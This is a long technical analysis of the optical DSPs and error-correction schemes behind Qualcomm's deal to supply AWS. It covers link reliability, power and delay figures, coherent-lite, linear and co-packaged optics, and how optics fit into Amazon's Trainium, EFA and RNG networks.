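*200 Gbps Ethernet Forward Error Correction FEC Analysis*, a technical article on error-correction options for these lanes, gives a limit of 2.4 wrong bits in 10,000 on the optical part of a link that uses KP4 error correction alone. That allows 51 million wrong bits per second on each lane. In an IEEE file (2025), a comment on a draft of the standard proposed an almost identical target of 4.56 wrong PAM4 symbols in 10,000 and paired it with a rate of 3.82 failed blocks in ten trillion.

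These two targets are consistent. If each wrong symbol contains one wrong bit, a 5,440-bit block has 1.24 errors on average. If the errors are random, the chance that a block has 16 or more wrong units is about 3.8 in ten trillion. A 1.6T link sends 312.5 million blocks per second in each direction, so a link operating at the limit would fail to repair one block about every 2.3 hours.

Good links do far better. Lightwave's *Fiberstamp* (2026), an entry on a 1.6T product from the module maker Fiberstamp, gives one wrong bit per 100 million before correction over 500 meters of fiber. The figure comes from the vendor and is presumably for a new module with clean connectors. At that rate, only about one block in 18,000 would contain any error, and random noise would practically never produce 16 errors in one block.

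With most current data-center modules, the sending host encodes the data with KP4 and the receiving host decodes it. Farhood and colleagues describe today's module DSPs as mainly retimers and rate converters that pass the code through without decoding it. The receiving host then corrects errors from both electrical connections and the fiber together. The O200's listed features also include a KP4 encoder and decoder, so it could correct errors from the first electrical connection before they reach the fiber, but this would add delay and use more power.

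### The inner code and an unfinished standard

The inner code protects only the optical part of the link. It is weak on its own because a simple decoder can correct only one wrong bit in a block of 128. If a block has more than one wrong bit, the decoder may flip a bit that was correct. *200 Gbps Ethernet Forward Error Correction FEC Analysis* puts the chance of this at up to 50 percent. The simple decoder gains 1.5 decibels against random errors but only 0.3 against bursts.

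Two additions make the code much more useful. First, the decoder can start by testing corrections to the most doubtful symbols, those whose readings were closest to the boundary between two levels. Second, interleaving fills each inner block with twelve ten-bit units from twelve different KP4 blocks, so if the inner decoder fails, it damages at most one unit in each, which KP4 can easily repair.

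Together, these measures raise the permitted error rate on the fiber from 2.4 to 48 wrong bits in 10,000, which is more than a billion wrong bits per second per lane. That is equivalent to tolerating 2.8 decibels more noise. The measures also require about 6.8 percent more symbols per second, which makes the channel harder to equalize, and they add some delay.

IEEE participants changed their plans about which links need the inner code. A proposal filed with IEEE (2023) used KP4 alone for a two-kilometer 800G link. In later comments on the draft, collected by IEEE, the inner code distinguishes the two-kilometer types, including the 1.6T type 1.6TBASE-DR8-2, from the shorter ones. A 500-meter 1.6T link would therefore run at 106.25 gigabaud and a two-kilometer one at 113.4375.

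Some vendors omit the inner code at the longer distance. Lightwave's *Eoptolink* describes that company's 1.6T modules, which reach two kilometers at 212.5 gigabits per lane with no extra code on the optical side. Both ends of a link have to use the same scheme because the two schemes have different symbol rates. This is easier for a company like AWS, which controls both ends, than for someone connecting equipment from many owners.

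Qualcomm lists the O200's inner-code circuit as compliant with IEEE 802.3dj, the new part of the Ethernet standard that covers 200-gigabit lanes. 802.3dj was still a draft when Qualcomm and Amazon announced their agreement. In July, D'Ambrosia (2026) asked for more time for the project in *IEEE P802.3dj Task Force Closing Report* and planned another ballot for August. The task force was still resolving comments in mid-September, many of them about how to measure optical transmitters (IEEE, 2026). Kerner reported that month that final approval could come before the end of the year.

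Late changes to measurement methods are unlikely to require a new chip, but they could affect which modules pass a test. Qualcomm is well placed to follow these changes because the draft's chief editor, Matt Brown, works there and previously worked at Alphawave.

### Power and delay

Vendor figures for a 1.6T module with a full DSP agree fairly well on 24 to 26 watts, though vendors have an interest in a low number for their own product and a high one for the alternative. Marvell's *Dropping Optical Power for AI* gives 24 watts for a module with a full Marvell DSP and Coherent optics, and presents this as low. Fiberstamp's product uses less than 21 watts, which Lightwave's entry puts at about 20 percent below conventional designs, implying roughly 26 watts for those. Marvell's *Ara T Improving AI ROI with DSPs* gives about 16 watts for a module that processes only outgoing signals and a saving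 of more than 35 percent, which implies a baseline of about 25 watts. Qualcomm has not published a figure for the O200.

At 24 watts, a module uses 15 picojoules per bit delivered. *Graphene Electro-Absorption Modulators for Energy-Efficient and High-Speed Optical Transceivers* (Tiberi, 2025), which argues for a modulator that would need less processing, reports, citing earlier work, that the DSP accounts for more than half the power of data-center optical links. That share was not measured on a 1.6T module, but Marvell's saving makes it plausible. If leaving out only the receiving half of the DSP cuts a module's power by over a third, the whole chip could well use half.

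At 24 watts each, 100,000 modules would draw 2.4 megawatts, or about 21 gigawatt-hours over a year of continuous use. The DSPs would use roughly half of that. Cutting each module's power by one watt would save 100 kilowatts, not counting the power saved on cooling.

Marvell says some high-end accelerators now need up to 18 modules each to work at full bandwidth. At that ratio, a cluster of only about 5,600 accelerators would use 100,000 modules, and 24-watt modules would add 432 watts per accelerator. Marvell sells chips for these modules and picked an extreme case, so most clusters probably need fewer per accelerator.

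Most published delay figures come from work on the standard. Decoding KP4 takes about 55 nanoseconds on an 800G port with four interleaved blocks, according to *200 Gbps Ethernet Forward Error Correction FEC Analysis*. Nearly half of that time is spent waiting for the four blocks to arrive, which takes 25.6 nanoseconds. Farhood and colleagues give about 56 nanoseconds for the inner code and its interleaver in the same arrangement, and about 140 nanoseconds if the host interleaves only two blocks.

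KP4 and the inner code each add about 55 nanoseconds per link, the time light takes to travel about 11 meters of fiber. That makes little difference on a two-kilometer link, where light takes ten microseconds, but between neighboring racks the codes can add more delay than the fiber does. A packet that crosses three switches travels over four optical links, so KP4 adds about 220 nanoseconds, and the inner code adds about 220 more if every link uses it. Equalization and MLSD add an unknown amount, because Qualcomm calls the O200 "low-latency" without giving a figure.

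### Where links fail

Correction leaves almost no errors from random noise on a healthy link, but operators still lose data regularly. *Ordered Chaos* (2026), a paper on routing traffic around faults, assumes that each link corrupts five packets in 100,000, a rate it describes as consistent with reported values. A link that met the standard's limit would corrupt far fewer, even if each packet spanned several KP4 blocks. The losses must therefore come mainly from links that no longer meet the limit, and the paper lists the usual causes as aging optics, worn connectors and faults in chips.

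Dirt is another cause, especially in new buildings. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes AI data centers that have to connect hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables within months. Dust from construction can get onto the connectors, and the affected links then have high error rates, fail to start or "flap" (drop out and come back). A DSP cannot restore the blocked light, but a stronger one can tolerate a dimmer signal.

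Flaps are much more common than permanent failures. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), an optical transceiver averages millions of hours between permanent failures and hundreds of thousands of hours between flaps. If each link flapped once every 200,000 hours, 100,000 links would produce 12 flaps a day. *Ordered Chaos* cites 5,000 to 60,000 a day in production clusters, which is hundreds of times more. Larger clusters explain part of the gap, but even ten million links would produce only 1,200 flaps a day at that rate. Most likely, a few bad links flap repeatedly, which would make an average for healthy modules a poor guide to what operators deal with.

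How much a faulty transceiver disrupts a training job depends on the network around it. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes an OpenAI training run with 50,000 GPUs in which one faulty transceiver on a switch made four links flap, or drop and reconnect, in quick succession. Throughput fell by about 25 percent for a minute and then recovered completely. The network could send traffic over other paths, and its operators gave low priority to repairing ordinary flaps between switches. A flapping transceiver on a server's network card was more serious, because the card lost all its ports at once and its connections failed. The paper describes such events as rare.

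Older designs have less protection. *SHIFT* (2025) cites Alibaba data that attribute 6.7 percent of all training failures to optics and 9.1 percent to network cards. None of these operators' figures isolates 1.6T modules or covers Qualcomm's chips. Faster lanes leave less margin for a dirty connector or an aging laser, but the inner code restores some of that margin, so it isn't clear whether 1.6T links will fail more often than 800G ones.

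Finding the faulty part can take longer than replacing it. *Ordered Chaos* cites data showing that locating a loss between switches or cards took 161 minutes on average. The O200 reports the signal-to-noise ratio and the number of errors the codes have corrected, and it can send a test signal back to its source to show which side of the module has the problem. If the number of corrected errors rose, AWS could clean a connector or replace a module before the link dropped any data.

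## Links between buildings and designs beyond 1.6 terabits

The O200's reach is enough for links within one very large building or between two buildings close together. Qualcomm's chip for longer links, the CO400, encodes data differently. The agreement with Amazon also covers "future-generation solutions", which could mean several quite different designs, some of which need no optical DSP.

### Eight bits in one symbol

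PAM4 encodes data only in the brightness of light. In coherent-lite, a modulator builds the light wave from two components a quarter of a cycle apart. Each component can take four values, which gives 16 combinations, or four bits, in a scheme called 16-QAM (quadrature amplitude modulation). Light also has two polarizations, directions of vibration at right angles to each other, and each can carry its own 16-QAM signal, so one symbol carries eight bits.

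Carrying 400 gigabits per second at eight bits per symbol takes 50 billion symbols per second, plus extra for error correction. An O200 lane needs about twice that symbol rate to carry half as much data. The CO400 sends two 400-gigabit wavelengths, for a total of 800 gigabits per second.

A photodiode measures only power, so it can't detect phase by itself. A coherent receiver gets around this by mixing the incoming light with a steady beam from a local laser. If the incoming wave has amplitude S, the steady beam has amplitude L and the phase difference between them is φ, the photodiode measures

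S² + L² + 2SL cos φ.

The last term depends on the phase, and a strong local beam makes it larger. The receiver repeats the measurement with the local beam shifted by a quarter of a cycle to get the second component, and makes both measurements for each polarization. Fiber rotates the polarization unpredictably, so the two signals arrive mixed and the DSP must separate them.

The local beam also makes the receiver more sensitive. *Coherent-Lite for beyond 400GbE*, a proposal from Google (Lam, Zhou and Liu, 2021), puts the gain at ten decibels, which means the receiver could work with a tenth of the light, but notes that losses in the modulator offset some of that gain.

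### How far PAM4 can go

A fast signal contains a spread of wavelengths, which travel through glass at slightly different speeds. This chromatic dispersion shifts the phases of the signal's components. A coherent receiver measures the phases, so its DSP can reverse the shift. In a PAM4 receiver, which detects only brightness, the shifted components partly cancel each other and some frequencies fade. *Spectrally and Power Efficient Optical Communication Systems* (2018) describes this fading as a limit on reach even near 1,310 nanometers. An equalizer can boost a weak frequency but can't restore one that has vanished, so electronic correction in such links is only partial, as *Advanced Digital Signal Processing Techniques for High-Speed Optical Communications Links* (2019) explains.

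Doubling the symbol rate doubles the spread of wavelengths and halves the time available for each symbol, so the reach falls to a quarter. Lam and colleagues estimated a limit of about four kilometers for 100-gigabit PAM4 lanes, one kilometer at 200 gigabits and 250 meters at 400. These estimates are for modules that send four widely spaced wavelengths through one fiber, with some wavelengths far from the one with the least dispersion.

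PAM4 performed much better at 200 gigabits than Google had feared. According to Cignal AI's market-research report *Coherent Lite Technology Applications and Forecast 2Q26* (2026), it worked at up to ten kilometers, which removed the need for coherent-lite at 800G. Marvell's *O-Band Coherent, An Idea Whose Time Is Nearly Here* also gives a reach of ten kilometers for 1.6T modules that use the company's PAM4 chip, but calls that distance extremely challenging at 400 gigabits per lane. The CO400's clearest technical advantage is therefore between ten and 20 kilometers, or on shorter routes that lose a lot of light.

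Like the PAM4 modules, the CO400 works in the O-band, a low-dispersion range around 1,310 nanometers. Long-distance coherent links use the C-band, around 1,550 nanometers, where fiber loses less light but dispersion is much greater. These links need DSPs with large filters to undo the dispersion, and their lasers are usually tunable. Marvell argues that O-band links can use a simpler DSP and cheaper fixed-wavelength lasers. But ordinary fiber loses about a third of a decibel per kilometer in the O-band, so only about a fifth of the light is left after 20 kilometers, before any connector losses. The coherent receiver's extra sensitivity helps make up for the lost light.

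### Parts, power and compatibility

Lam and colleagues counted four modulators for a single-wavelength coherent module, the same as for a PAM4 module with four lanes. By that count, a CO400 module needs four for each of its two wavelengths, or eight in total, as many as an 800G PAM4 module with eight 100-gigabit lanes. The CO400 module can use fewer lasers, but it needs optics to split the polarizations and mix in the local beam. Its modulators need twice the drive swing for the same ideal peak power, and its DSP is more complex.

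Qualcomm lists DSP control of the laser as a way to use low-cost lasers. The phase of the light from cheaper lasers wanders more, and the receiver in a coherent link can mistake this phase noise for data. The problem shrinks as the data rate rises, according to *Scaling Laws for Unamplified Coherent Transmission in Next-generation Short-Reach and Access Networks* (2021), because the phase has less time to drift during each symbol.

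That paper also cites earlier work in which a 400-gigabit coherent link used about as much power as four 100-gigabit lanes with direct detection, the method PAM4 links use. Qualcomm has published no power figure for the CO400, so it's unclear whether the chip achieves this. Gazettabyte, an optical-industry news site, reports that 1.6T coherent modules with a reach of 80 to 120 kilometers are expected to use 30 watts or more. A design with a shorter reach should use less power.

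CO400 modules also could not communicate with modules that use 800LR, an 800G coherent link defined by the OIF, an industry group that writes specifications for optical equipment. 800LR reaches up to ten kilometers and uses a single wavelength, while the CO400 splits the same data between two. Alphawave Semi's *Co-Wave AW400-O 800G Coherent-lite DSP*, a product brief for what appears to be the same chip under its earlier name, also lists a proprietary low-delay error-correction option. Both ends of a link must use the same error correction, so using this option would tie AWS to one chip supplier.

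### A job split over 20 kilometers

Light takes about 100 microseconds to travel through 20 kilometers of fiber, and the reply takes just as long. By comparison, the OIF's target for 1.6T coherent-lite is a delay below 300 nanoseconds, according to Gazettabyte. Light travels through 60 meters of fiber in 300 nanoseconds.

The effect of a 0.1-millisecond delay depends on how often the two sides exchange data. Llama 3.1's largest version has 126 layers, and standard tensor parallelism combines partial results twice per layer. If half of the accelerators for each layer were in another building 20 kilometers away, each token (a word or part of a word) would need 252 exchanges. The fiber alone would add about 25 milliseconds per token, limiting each user to about 40 tokens per second even if computation took no time. At 20 meters, the same exchanges would add only 25 microseconds.

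Operators could instead put the first 63 layers in one building and the rest in the other. Each token would then cross the fiber once in each direction, which adds only 0.2 milliseconds. Running a complete copy of the model in each building would avoid the problem altogether, if both have enough accelerators.

Training can work over this distance if each building processes its own batch of examples and the two exchange their updates once per step. The updates for a model of Llama's size total 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. One 800G link would take 8.1 seconds to send them in one direction, and 100 links would take 0.08 seconds. Both times are far longer than light takes to travel between the buildings, so the number and speed of the links matter more than the delay.

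Longer links also slow recovery from errors and require more memory in switches. A full 800G link 20 kilometers long has 10 megabytes of data in transit. When the far end detects a lost packet, its notice takes at least 0.1 milliseconds to reach the sender, and the replacement takes another 0.1 milliseconds to arrive. Switches that pause a sender to avoid losing data need enough memory to hold everything that arrives before the pause takes effect, about 20 megabytes for each such link.

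### Would AWS use it between buildings?

The announcement refers to connections "within Amazon data center networks", so any use of Qualcomm's chips between buildings is an inference. The main evidence is that Qualcomm markets its DSP line for links inside data centers, across campuses and between data centers. The CO400 also has optional encryption, which is useful for data that leaves a building.

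Recent evidence weakens the inference. Cignal AI reported in July 2026 that no customer had placed a volume order for coherent-lite at 800G or 1.6T, and that Amazon, which had originally pushed for the 1.6T version to connect buildings on a campus, had since "moved on to other options". Alphawave Semi described the chip as suitable for 1.6T modules, presumably with two chips in each. But Amazon would need a new reason to choose that arrangement after turning away from 1.6T coherent-lite, and PAM4 now covers most campus distances.

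Coherent-lite could still return at higher speeds. Cignal AI sees the next opportunities in a custom 2.4T project for Google and then at 3.2T, where it expects PAM4 to be inadequate even over two kilometers.

### 400-gigabit lanes

The most direct successor to today's modules doubles the speed of each lane again, to 400 gigabits per second. Eight such lanes make a 3.2T module, and four make a 1.6T module with half as many modulators and detectors as today's. Broadcom introduced a DSP for the four-lane module in March 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Broadcom Debuts 3nm 400G/lane Optical DSP* (2026). It takes in eight electrical lanes of 200 gigabits per second and sends the data out over four optical lanes of 400, so optics can move to 400-gigabit lanes before switches do.

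The electrical side is harder. A PAM4 lane carrying 400 gigabits of useful data needs components that respond well at about 106 gigahertz, but today's connectors limit the electrical path to roughly 90. Klempa, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OIF CEI-448Gbps*, compared three ways of signaling:

| Signaling | Levels | Highest frequency needed | Signal-to-noise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAM4 | 4 | 106 GHz | – |
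| PAM6 | 6 | 85 GHz | 3.6 dB |
| PAM8 | 8 | 72 GHz | 6.1 dB |

PAM6 would fit within the connectors' limit, but the receiver could tolerate less than half as much noise as with PAM4. The slides suggest compensating with an inner code on the electrical links, similar to the one that some 200-gigabit optical links already use. The proposed codes would increase the data sent by 1.5 to 6 percent and add 50 to 200 nanoseconds of decoding delay. New connectors would allow the links to keep using PAM4, but the new modules might not fit AWS's existing type of port.

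The OIF began work on two electrical standards for this speed in February 2026, one for connections between a chip and a module and one for longer copper paths. It had not chosen the signaling method by March. Servicing would change little, because a technician could still replace a failed module from the front of the switch.

This route would sustain demand for DSPs, because every module would still need one and the chip would have more distortion to correct. A 3.2T module would replace two 1.6T modules, so suppliers might sell fewer chips for the same total capacity, but each would probably cost more.

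### Modules with half a DSP or none

Linear optics removes the DSP from the module. The driver and amplifier remain, and the SerDes in the switch or network card corrects the distortion from the whole path: the first circuit board, the modulator, the fiber, the detector and the second board. In a half-retimed design, the module's DSP cleans up the outgoing signal, and the host corrects the incoming one.

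Mike Klempa, a Qualcomm engineer who came from Alphawave, presented energy figures for these designs at an optical-networking conference in March. *Energy Efficient Interfaces* (Klempa, Hutchins and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the energy figures and loss limits below. Each value in the power column is the energy figure multiplied by 1.6 terabits per second.

| Design | Energy per bit | Power at 1.6T | Electrical loss allowed |
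|---|---|---|---|
| Full DSP | 15–19 pJ | 24–30 W | Over 35 dB |
| DSP for outgoing signals only | 10–12 pJ | 16–19 W | About 26 dB |
| Linear module | 5–6 pJ | 8–10 W | 22 dB |
| Linear, co-packaged | 4–5 pJ | 6–8 W | 22 dB |

The same slides summarize hyperscalers' energy targets, which range from below 12 picojoules per bit to below four for scale-up links. A module with a full DSP misses even the loosest target. If AWS's targets are similar, it has a strong reason to consider alternatives to the kind of module the O200 is designed for. But the savings may be smaller in practice, because the first two rows match the power of whole modules and so probably leave out the power for the extra work that the host's SerDes does in a linear design.

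Removing the DSP also removes the boundary between the electrical and optical parts of a link. With a full DSP, a module maker can test its product against a standard and expect it to work in any compliant switch. A linear module's performance depends on the switch chip and circuit board, so buyers have to approve combinations of equipment. Faults are also harder to find because no chip in the module can measure the signal partway along the link.

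Short electrical paths make linear designs easier, which may be why Alavirad (2026), in *Architectural Trends in Optical Interconnects for the AI Scale-Up Fabric*, a Dell presentation, expects these modules to reach the market first on network cards. At 400 gigabits per lane, the OIF's list of possible interfaces has a question mark next to linear connections to plug-in modules. If linear connections prove impractical at that speed, DSP makers could regain in the next generation the business they lose to linear designs.

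Qualcomm loses a DSP sale with every fully linear module. It could recover some of that business by putting its SerDes circuits into the chips at each end of the link, including custom chips for Amazon.

### Optics inside the package

Co-packaged optics moves the optical parts from the front panel into the same package as the switch or accelerator. This shortens the electrical path from centimeters to millimeters, which cuts signal loss by about four decibels and removes the need for a DSP, according to NAND Research's *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain*. The laser often stays outside the package in a replaceable unit, because heat shortens its life and it is a likely point of failure.

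Co-packaged optics save only a little more power than linear modules. Their larger benefit is fitting more bandwidth along the edge of a chip. Klempa and colleagues give about 0.9 terabits per second per millimeter of edge for plug-in modules and about 2.0 for co-packaged optics, counting both directions. A 25-millimeter edge would therefore carry about 22 terabits per second with plug-in modules and 50 with co-packaged optics. Scale-up networks, which need roughly ten times the bandwidth of scale-out networks, would benefit most.

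A failed optical part inside the package could put an expensive processor or switch out of service. Near-packaged optics reduces this risk by placing the optics just outside the package, but it uses somewhat more power and performs somewhat worse. Nvidia's design uses detachable optical assemblies. Early evidence is encouraging. Semiconductor Engineering's *All AI Data Center Interconnects Will Be Optical Within 5 Years* reported that Meta compared co-packaged and plug-in optics in scale-out switches and found the co-packaged version more reliable. But co-packaging prevents buyers from choosing the optics separately from the chip and makes it harder to change suppliers later.

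The same article, an opinion piece, predicts that co-packaged optics will replace plug-in modules within a few years. Nvidia and Broadcom already have it in initial production for scale-out switches, and Nvidia plans to use it for scale-up networks in 2028 alongside copper. If the prediction is right, the market for stand-alone optical DSPs will shrink just as Qualcomm is establishing itself there.

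### What Qualcomm has shown

Qualcomm is preparing for more than one of these outcomes. Its *Engineering the next era of purpose-built silicon* lists 448G interconnects (400-gigabit lanes, named for their raw speed), optical chiplets and co-packaged optics among the capabilities Qualcomm offers custom-chip customers. A chiplet is a small chip that shares a package with others. The page names no customer, and nothing public connects this work to AWS.

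The most developed example is a collaboration with Lightmatter, a company that makes optical connections for processors. In March 2026, the company announced samples of a co-packaged chiplet that carries 1.6 terabits per second through a single fiber (Lightmatter, 2026). It combines 16 wavelengths, each carrying about 100 gigabits per second of useful data, half the speed of an O200 lane. A typical 1.6T module for parallel fibers would use eight fibers in each direction.

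Qualcomm supplied the SerDes chiplet, continuing a project that began at Alphawave, and Lightmatter supplied the optics. Pialis described a path to 100 terabits per second per package in the announcement, which Fiber Optics Online published in full as *Lightmatter Achieves Record 1.6 Tbps Per Fiber To Accelerate AI Optical Interconnect* (2026). Lead customers could test the design with evaluation kits, but it was still some way from deployment. In August, Madhavan's *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) gave 64 terabits per second per package, equal to 40 modules at 1.6T, for a Lightmatter design with the same lane speed and number of wavelengths.

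In September, Qualcomm, Corning and the laser maker Lumentum prepared a demonstration of an optical link between chips. Telecompaper's *Lumentum joins Corning, Qualcomm for ECOC optical interconnect demo* describes a proof of concept that carries about one terabit per second per millimeter of chip edge, with a goal of four. The link uses many small lasers in parallel, an approach meant for scale-up networks.

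Of the candidates, 3.2T modules with 400-gigabit lanes fit the Amazon announcement best, because they would use the optical DSP technology that Qualcomm named in its release. Linear and co-packaged designs largely do without it. Co-packaged optics could reach Amazon later through custom chips, but Qualcomm may use them in its own products first. TECH+'s *QualcommのAIデータセンター向けDragonflyはCPOへ向かうのか？* (2026), a Japanese report on a Qualcomm talk in August, identifies the C1000 processor and the A300 AI accelerator, both due in 2028, as possible uses.

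## Where optical links are used in Amazon's AI clusters

AWS has not said where it will use Qualcomm's optical parts, but it has published details of its own network. The shortest links, which connect Trainium chips working on the same model, are mostly copper. Links between racks and between buildings use fiber.

### Inside an UltraServer

AWS rents out its Trainium3 chips in groups called UltraServers. AWS's technical documentation, *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture*, describes two sizes. The smaller has 64 chips in four servers, and the larger has 144 chips in 36 servers. In the larger, a switch in each server connects its four chips, and a second level of switches connects the servers. AWS calls the links NeuronLink and the switches NeuronSwitch.

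AWS gives each chip's NeuronLink bandwidth as about two terabytes per second. The links use PCIe, the standard that connects cards inside ordinary computers, at 64 gigabits per second per lane, according to *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025). If AWS's figure counts both directions, it matches 128 lanes, or about 8.2 terabits per second each way. Patel and colleagues count 144 lanes.

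Copper works well for lanes this slow. UltraServers built with the previous chip, Trainium2, use active electrical cables to connect servers across two racks. Trainium3 UltraServers also span two racks, so they probably use similar cables. In the 64-chip version, the switch trays sit in the middle of each rack, which keeps the longest connection short. AWS designs the system. According to Patel and colleagues, it planned to use three switch chips in succession, starting with two sizes of PCIe switch and then moving to a switch for UALink, a newer standard for connecting accelerators.

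Copper cables may not be enough for Trainium4, which AWS plans to release in the second half of 2027. At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS said that Trainium4 would connect up to 1,152 chips in one group and double the NeuronLink bandwidth, according to 智东西's Chinese report from the event, *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). At 72 chips per rack, as in the larger Trainium3 version, 1,152 chips would fill 16 racks. Active copper cables reach about three meters, so some of the links would probably have to be optical unless AWS packs the chips much more tightly.

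### From rack to rack

A separate network connects the UltraServers to each other using Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), AWS's networking technology. The larger UltraServer has 28.8 terabits per second of EFA bandwidth, or 200 gigabits per second per chip. That is about a fortieth of what each chip can send over NeuronLink. The hardware supports up to 400 gigabits per second per chip, but Patel and colleagues expected most racks to stay at 200.

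AWS used to favor copper for the short links in this network as well. Rob Kennedy, its vice president of network services, explained the change in a talk, which Kazuya published as an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Hundreds of thousands of thick copper cables no longer fit in the available rack space, but ordinary optical modules cost more and failed more often. AWS therefore developed what it calls ultra-short-reach optics, which limit cable length and use as few connectors as possible. Kennedy said these made the links between servers and the network three times as reliable and were better than copper. He gave no data rate, and it's unclear whether the modules contain a DSP.

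AWS also designed UltraSwitch, the first switch that the data reaches. Many AI clusters use "rails", in which the first accelerator in every server connects to one small network, the second accelerator to another, and so on. This keeps traffic on different rails apart, but a single broken link can stop a training job. Connecting all of a rack's accelerators to one switch lets traffic go around a broken link but causes more interference. UltraSwitch normally keeps traffic on rails and reroutes it when a link fails or becomes congested. AWS's control software can update the routes across a quarter of a million links in under half a second.

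Kennedy said that AWS had installed more than 300,000 switches and 40 million ports for machine learning in three years, an average of about 133 ports per switch. Patel and colleagues mention switches with capacities of 12.8, 25.6 and 51.2 terabits per second. The longer connections between switches need fiber, but AWS hasn't published the speeds of the modules they use or named the manufacturers.

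This network also serves Nvidia's chips. Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit* (2025) reported that one AWS design connected more than 20,000 GPUs with a delay of under ten microseconds. In a speech excerpted in Haranas's *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (2026), AWS chief executive Matt Garman said the company plans to install two million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years.

Inference can also depend on the network between racks. In a design AWS showed in December, Trainium3 or Trainium4 chips process the user's prompt and then pass the work over EFA to another chip, Trainium3SR, which generates the answer.

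### Between buildings

EFA also connects chips in separate buildings. Data Centre Magazine (2025) describes yellow EFA cables within and between the buildings of Project Rainier, the cluster AWS built for the AI company Anthropic. Kennedy said the cluster had begun with nearly 500,000 Trainium chips and had just grown to a million. The distances between buildings require fiber, but AWS has not published the speed of each link or the type of module.

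Some of AWS's fiber has a hollow core, in which light travels through air instead of glass. Kennedy said AWS had installed thousands of kilometers of it and that it cut delay by 30 percent. On a ten-kilometer link, that would reduce the delay from about 50 microseconds to 35. Kennedy did not say how much of this fiber serves AI clusters.

### RNG and the layered tree

Futurum associated Qualcomm's optical parts with a new AWS network that it called "RGN". AWS calls the network RNG, short for Resilient Network Graphs, and *RNG* (Bernardi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

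Most data centers arrange their switches as a tree, with each rack's switch connected to a middle layer and the middle layer connected to a top layer. To save money, operators often give the upper layers less capacity than the racks could use, which engineers call oversubscription. The paper illustrates the problem with 12 racks in groups of three. Each rack has two links to the middle layer, so a group has six, but only two links continue from there to the top. If one group has a lot of data to send to the others, it can use only those two links, even if the rest of the network is idle.

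RNG has no upper layers, so rack switches connect directly to one another, in a pattern that behaves like a random one. AWS splits each 400-gigabit port into four 100-gigabit lanes and sends each lane to a different switch, so one switch can have 64 or more direct neighbors.

This brings switches close together. In a network of 1,000 switches with 64 neighbors each, two switches share about four neighbors on average, and roughly 98 percent of pairs are at most two links apart. In a three-layer tree, the great majority of pairs are four links apart.

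RNG doesn't always use the shortest route, because there may be only a few of them and they would soon fill up. Its routing method, Spraypoint, first sends each stream of data to a randomly chosen neighbor. Other switches then guide it through a set of waypoints around the destination. For a network of this size, with one of the paper's standard settings, its formula gives the following mix of routes:

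| Links between the two rack switches | Share of routes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 25.6% |
| 4 | 67.9% |

The average is 3.6 links, only slightly below the tree's four. The larger benefit is the choice of routes. In simulations with the same settings, almost every pair of switches had more than 50 routes between them that shared no links.

Connecting thousands of switches at random by hand would create an unmanageable tangle, so AWS designed a sealed, unpowered optical device called a ShuffleBox. One side has 32 switch ports with four fiber pairs each, and the other has four ports with 32 pairs each for connecting to other ShuffleBoxes. Fixed internal wiring sends one pair from each switch port to each of the four ports on the other side. Technicians plug switches into random ports and connect the boxes to each other at random. The extra connectors weaken the light, and AWS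 disables any path with more than seven of them.

### Where the 40 percent comes from

AWS expects network equipment in its new design to use 40 percent less electricity than in its previous one, according to *The radical network redesign* (Rodger, 2026), Amazon's own account of the project. Rodger attributes the saving to having fewer devices but does not show the calculation. Bernardi and colleagues compare the number of switches but not their power use.

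Removing the upper layers also removes their optical modules, and ShuffleBoxes use no power. In a simulated network for about 61,000 servers, RNG needed 45 percent fewer switches than a tree with the same 3:1 oversubscription. If power use is proportional to the number of switches, that reduction is close to AWS's forecast. But the paper's savings range from 9 to 45 percent and are low when the tree has no oversubscription.

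AWS also claims to use 69 percent fewer networking devices, according to InfoQ (2026). If the power saving is 40 percent, either the average remaining device uses nearly twice as much power as the average device in the old network, or AWS used a different baseline for each figure.

*Goodbye, Leaf-and-Spine Networks* (2026), a post on the networking blog ipSpace, questioned another claim, that RNG carries up to a third more traffic. It argued that no network of this kind can outperform a tree with full capacity in its upper layers. The paper doesn't contradict this, because its gains are relative to an oversubscribed tree, which lacks that capacity. The post also noted that RNG needs more links per rack switch because each switch relays traffic for others. AWS therefore needs more rack switches for the same number of servers, which offsets part of the saving.

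RNG is mainly for ordinary cloud computing. InfoQ describes it as the default for most new AWS data centers without GPUs, and Bernardi and colleagues leave large-scale AI training to future work. Matt Rehder, AWS's vice president of network engineering, said in *Amazon Thinks the Future of Data Centers Depends on a Technical Problem* that AI training traffic is too coordinated to resemble a random graph. RNG also saves the least in networks that need full capacity at every level, as AI clusters tend to. It could still carry some AI-related traffic, because AI agents often run software tools on ordinary processors.

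AWS has separately claimed power savings of up to 40 percent for its AI clusters. insideHPC's *AWS Announces AI Servers with NVIDIA Blackwell* (2025) attributes that saving, along with 80 percent less cabling, to the third generation of AWS's UltraClusters. That announcement came almost a year before Amazon's account of RNG.

### How many 1.6T modules a cluster might need

AWS has not published the number of optical modules in any of its clusters. As an illustration, take 700 of the larger Trainium3 UltraServers, or 100,800 chips, and assume the following:

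- Each chip uses 200 gigabits per second of EFA bandwidth in each direction. One UltraServer then needs 28.8 terabits per second, or 18 full 1.6T links.
- Every level of the network has enough capacity for all the chips to send at full speed at once. Kennedy described AWS's AI clusters as "non-blocking", which means the same thing.
- Each switch has 64 ports at 1.6T, twice the capacity of the largest switch that Patel and colleagues mention.
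- Every link between switches has a 1.6T module at each end.
- NeuronLink stays on copper, and the count leaves out spares, storage and links to other clusters.

Each level of links between switches then needs 700 × 18 = 12,600 links and 25,200 modules.

The number of levels of links between switches depends on how AWS uses the ports. If each port connects to one other switch, two layers of switches can serve at most 16,384 chips, so the cluster needs three layers, with two levels of links between them. If AWS splits each port into eight 200-gigabit lanes that go to eight different switches, two layers can serve up to 131,072 chips, so one level of links is enough.

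The links from the servers to the first switches could add another 12,600 modules at 1.6T. A four-chip server needs only 800 gigabits per second, so one 1.6T module at the switch could serve two servers, each with its own 800G module.

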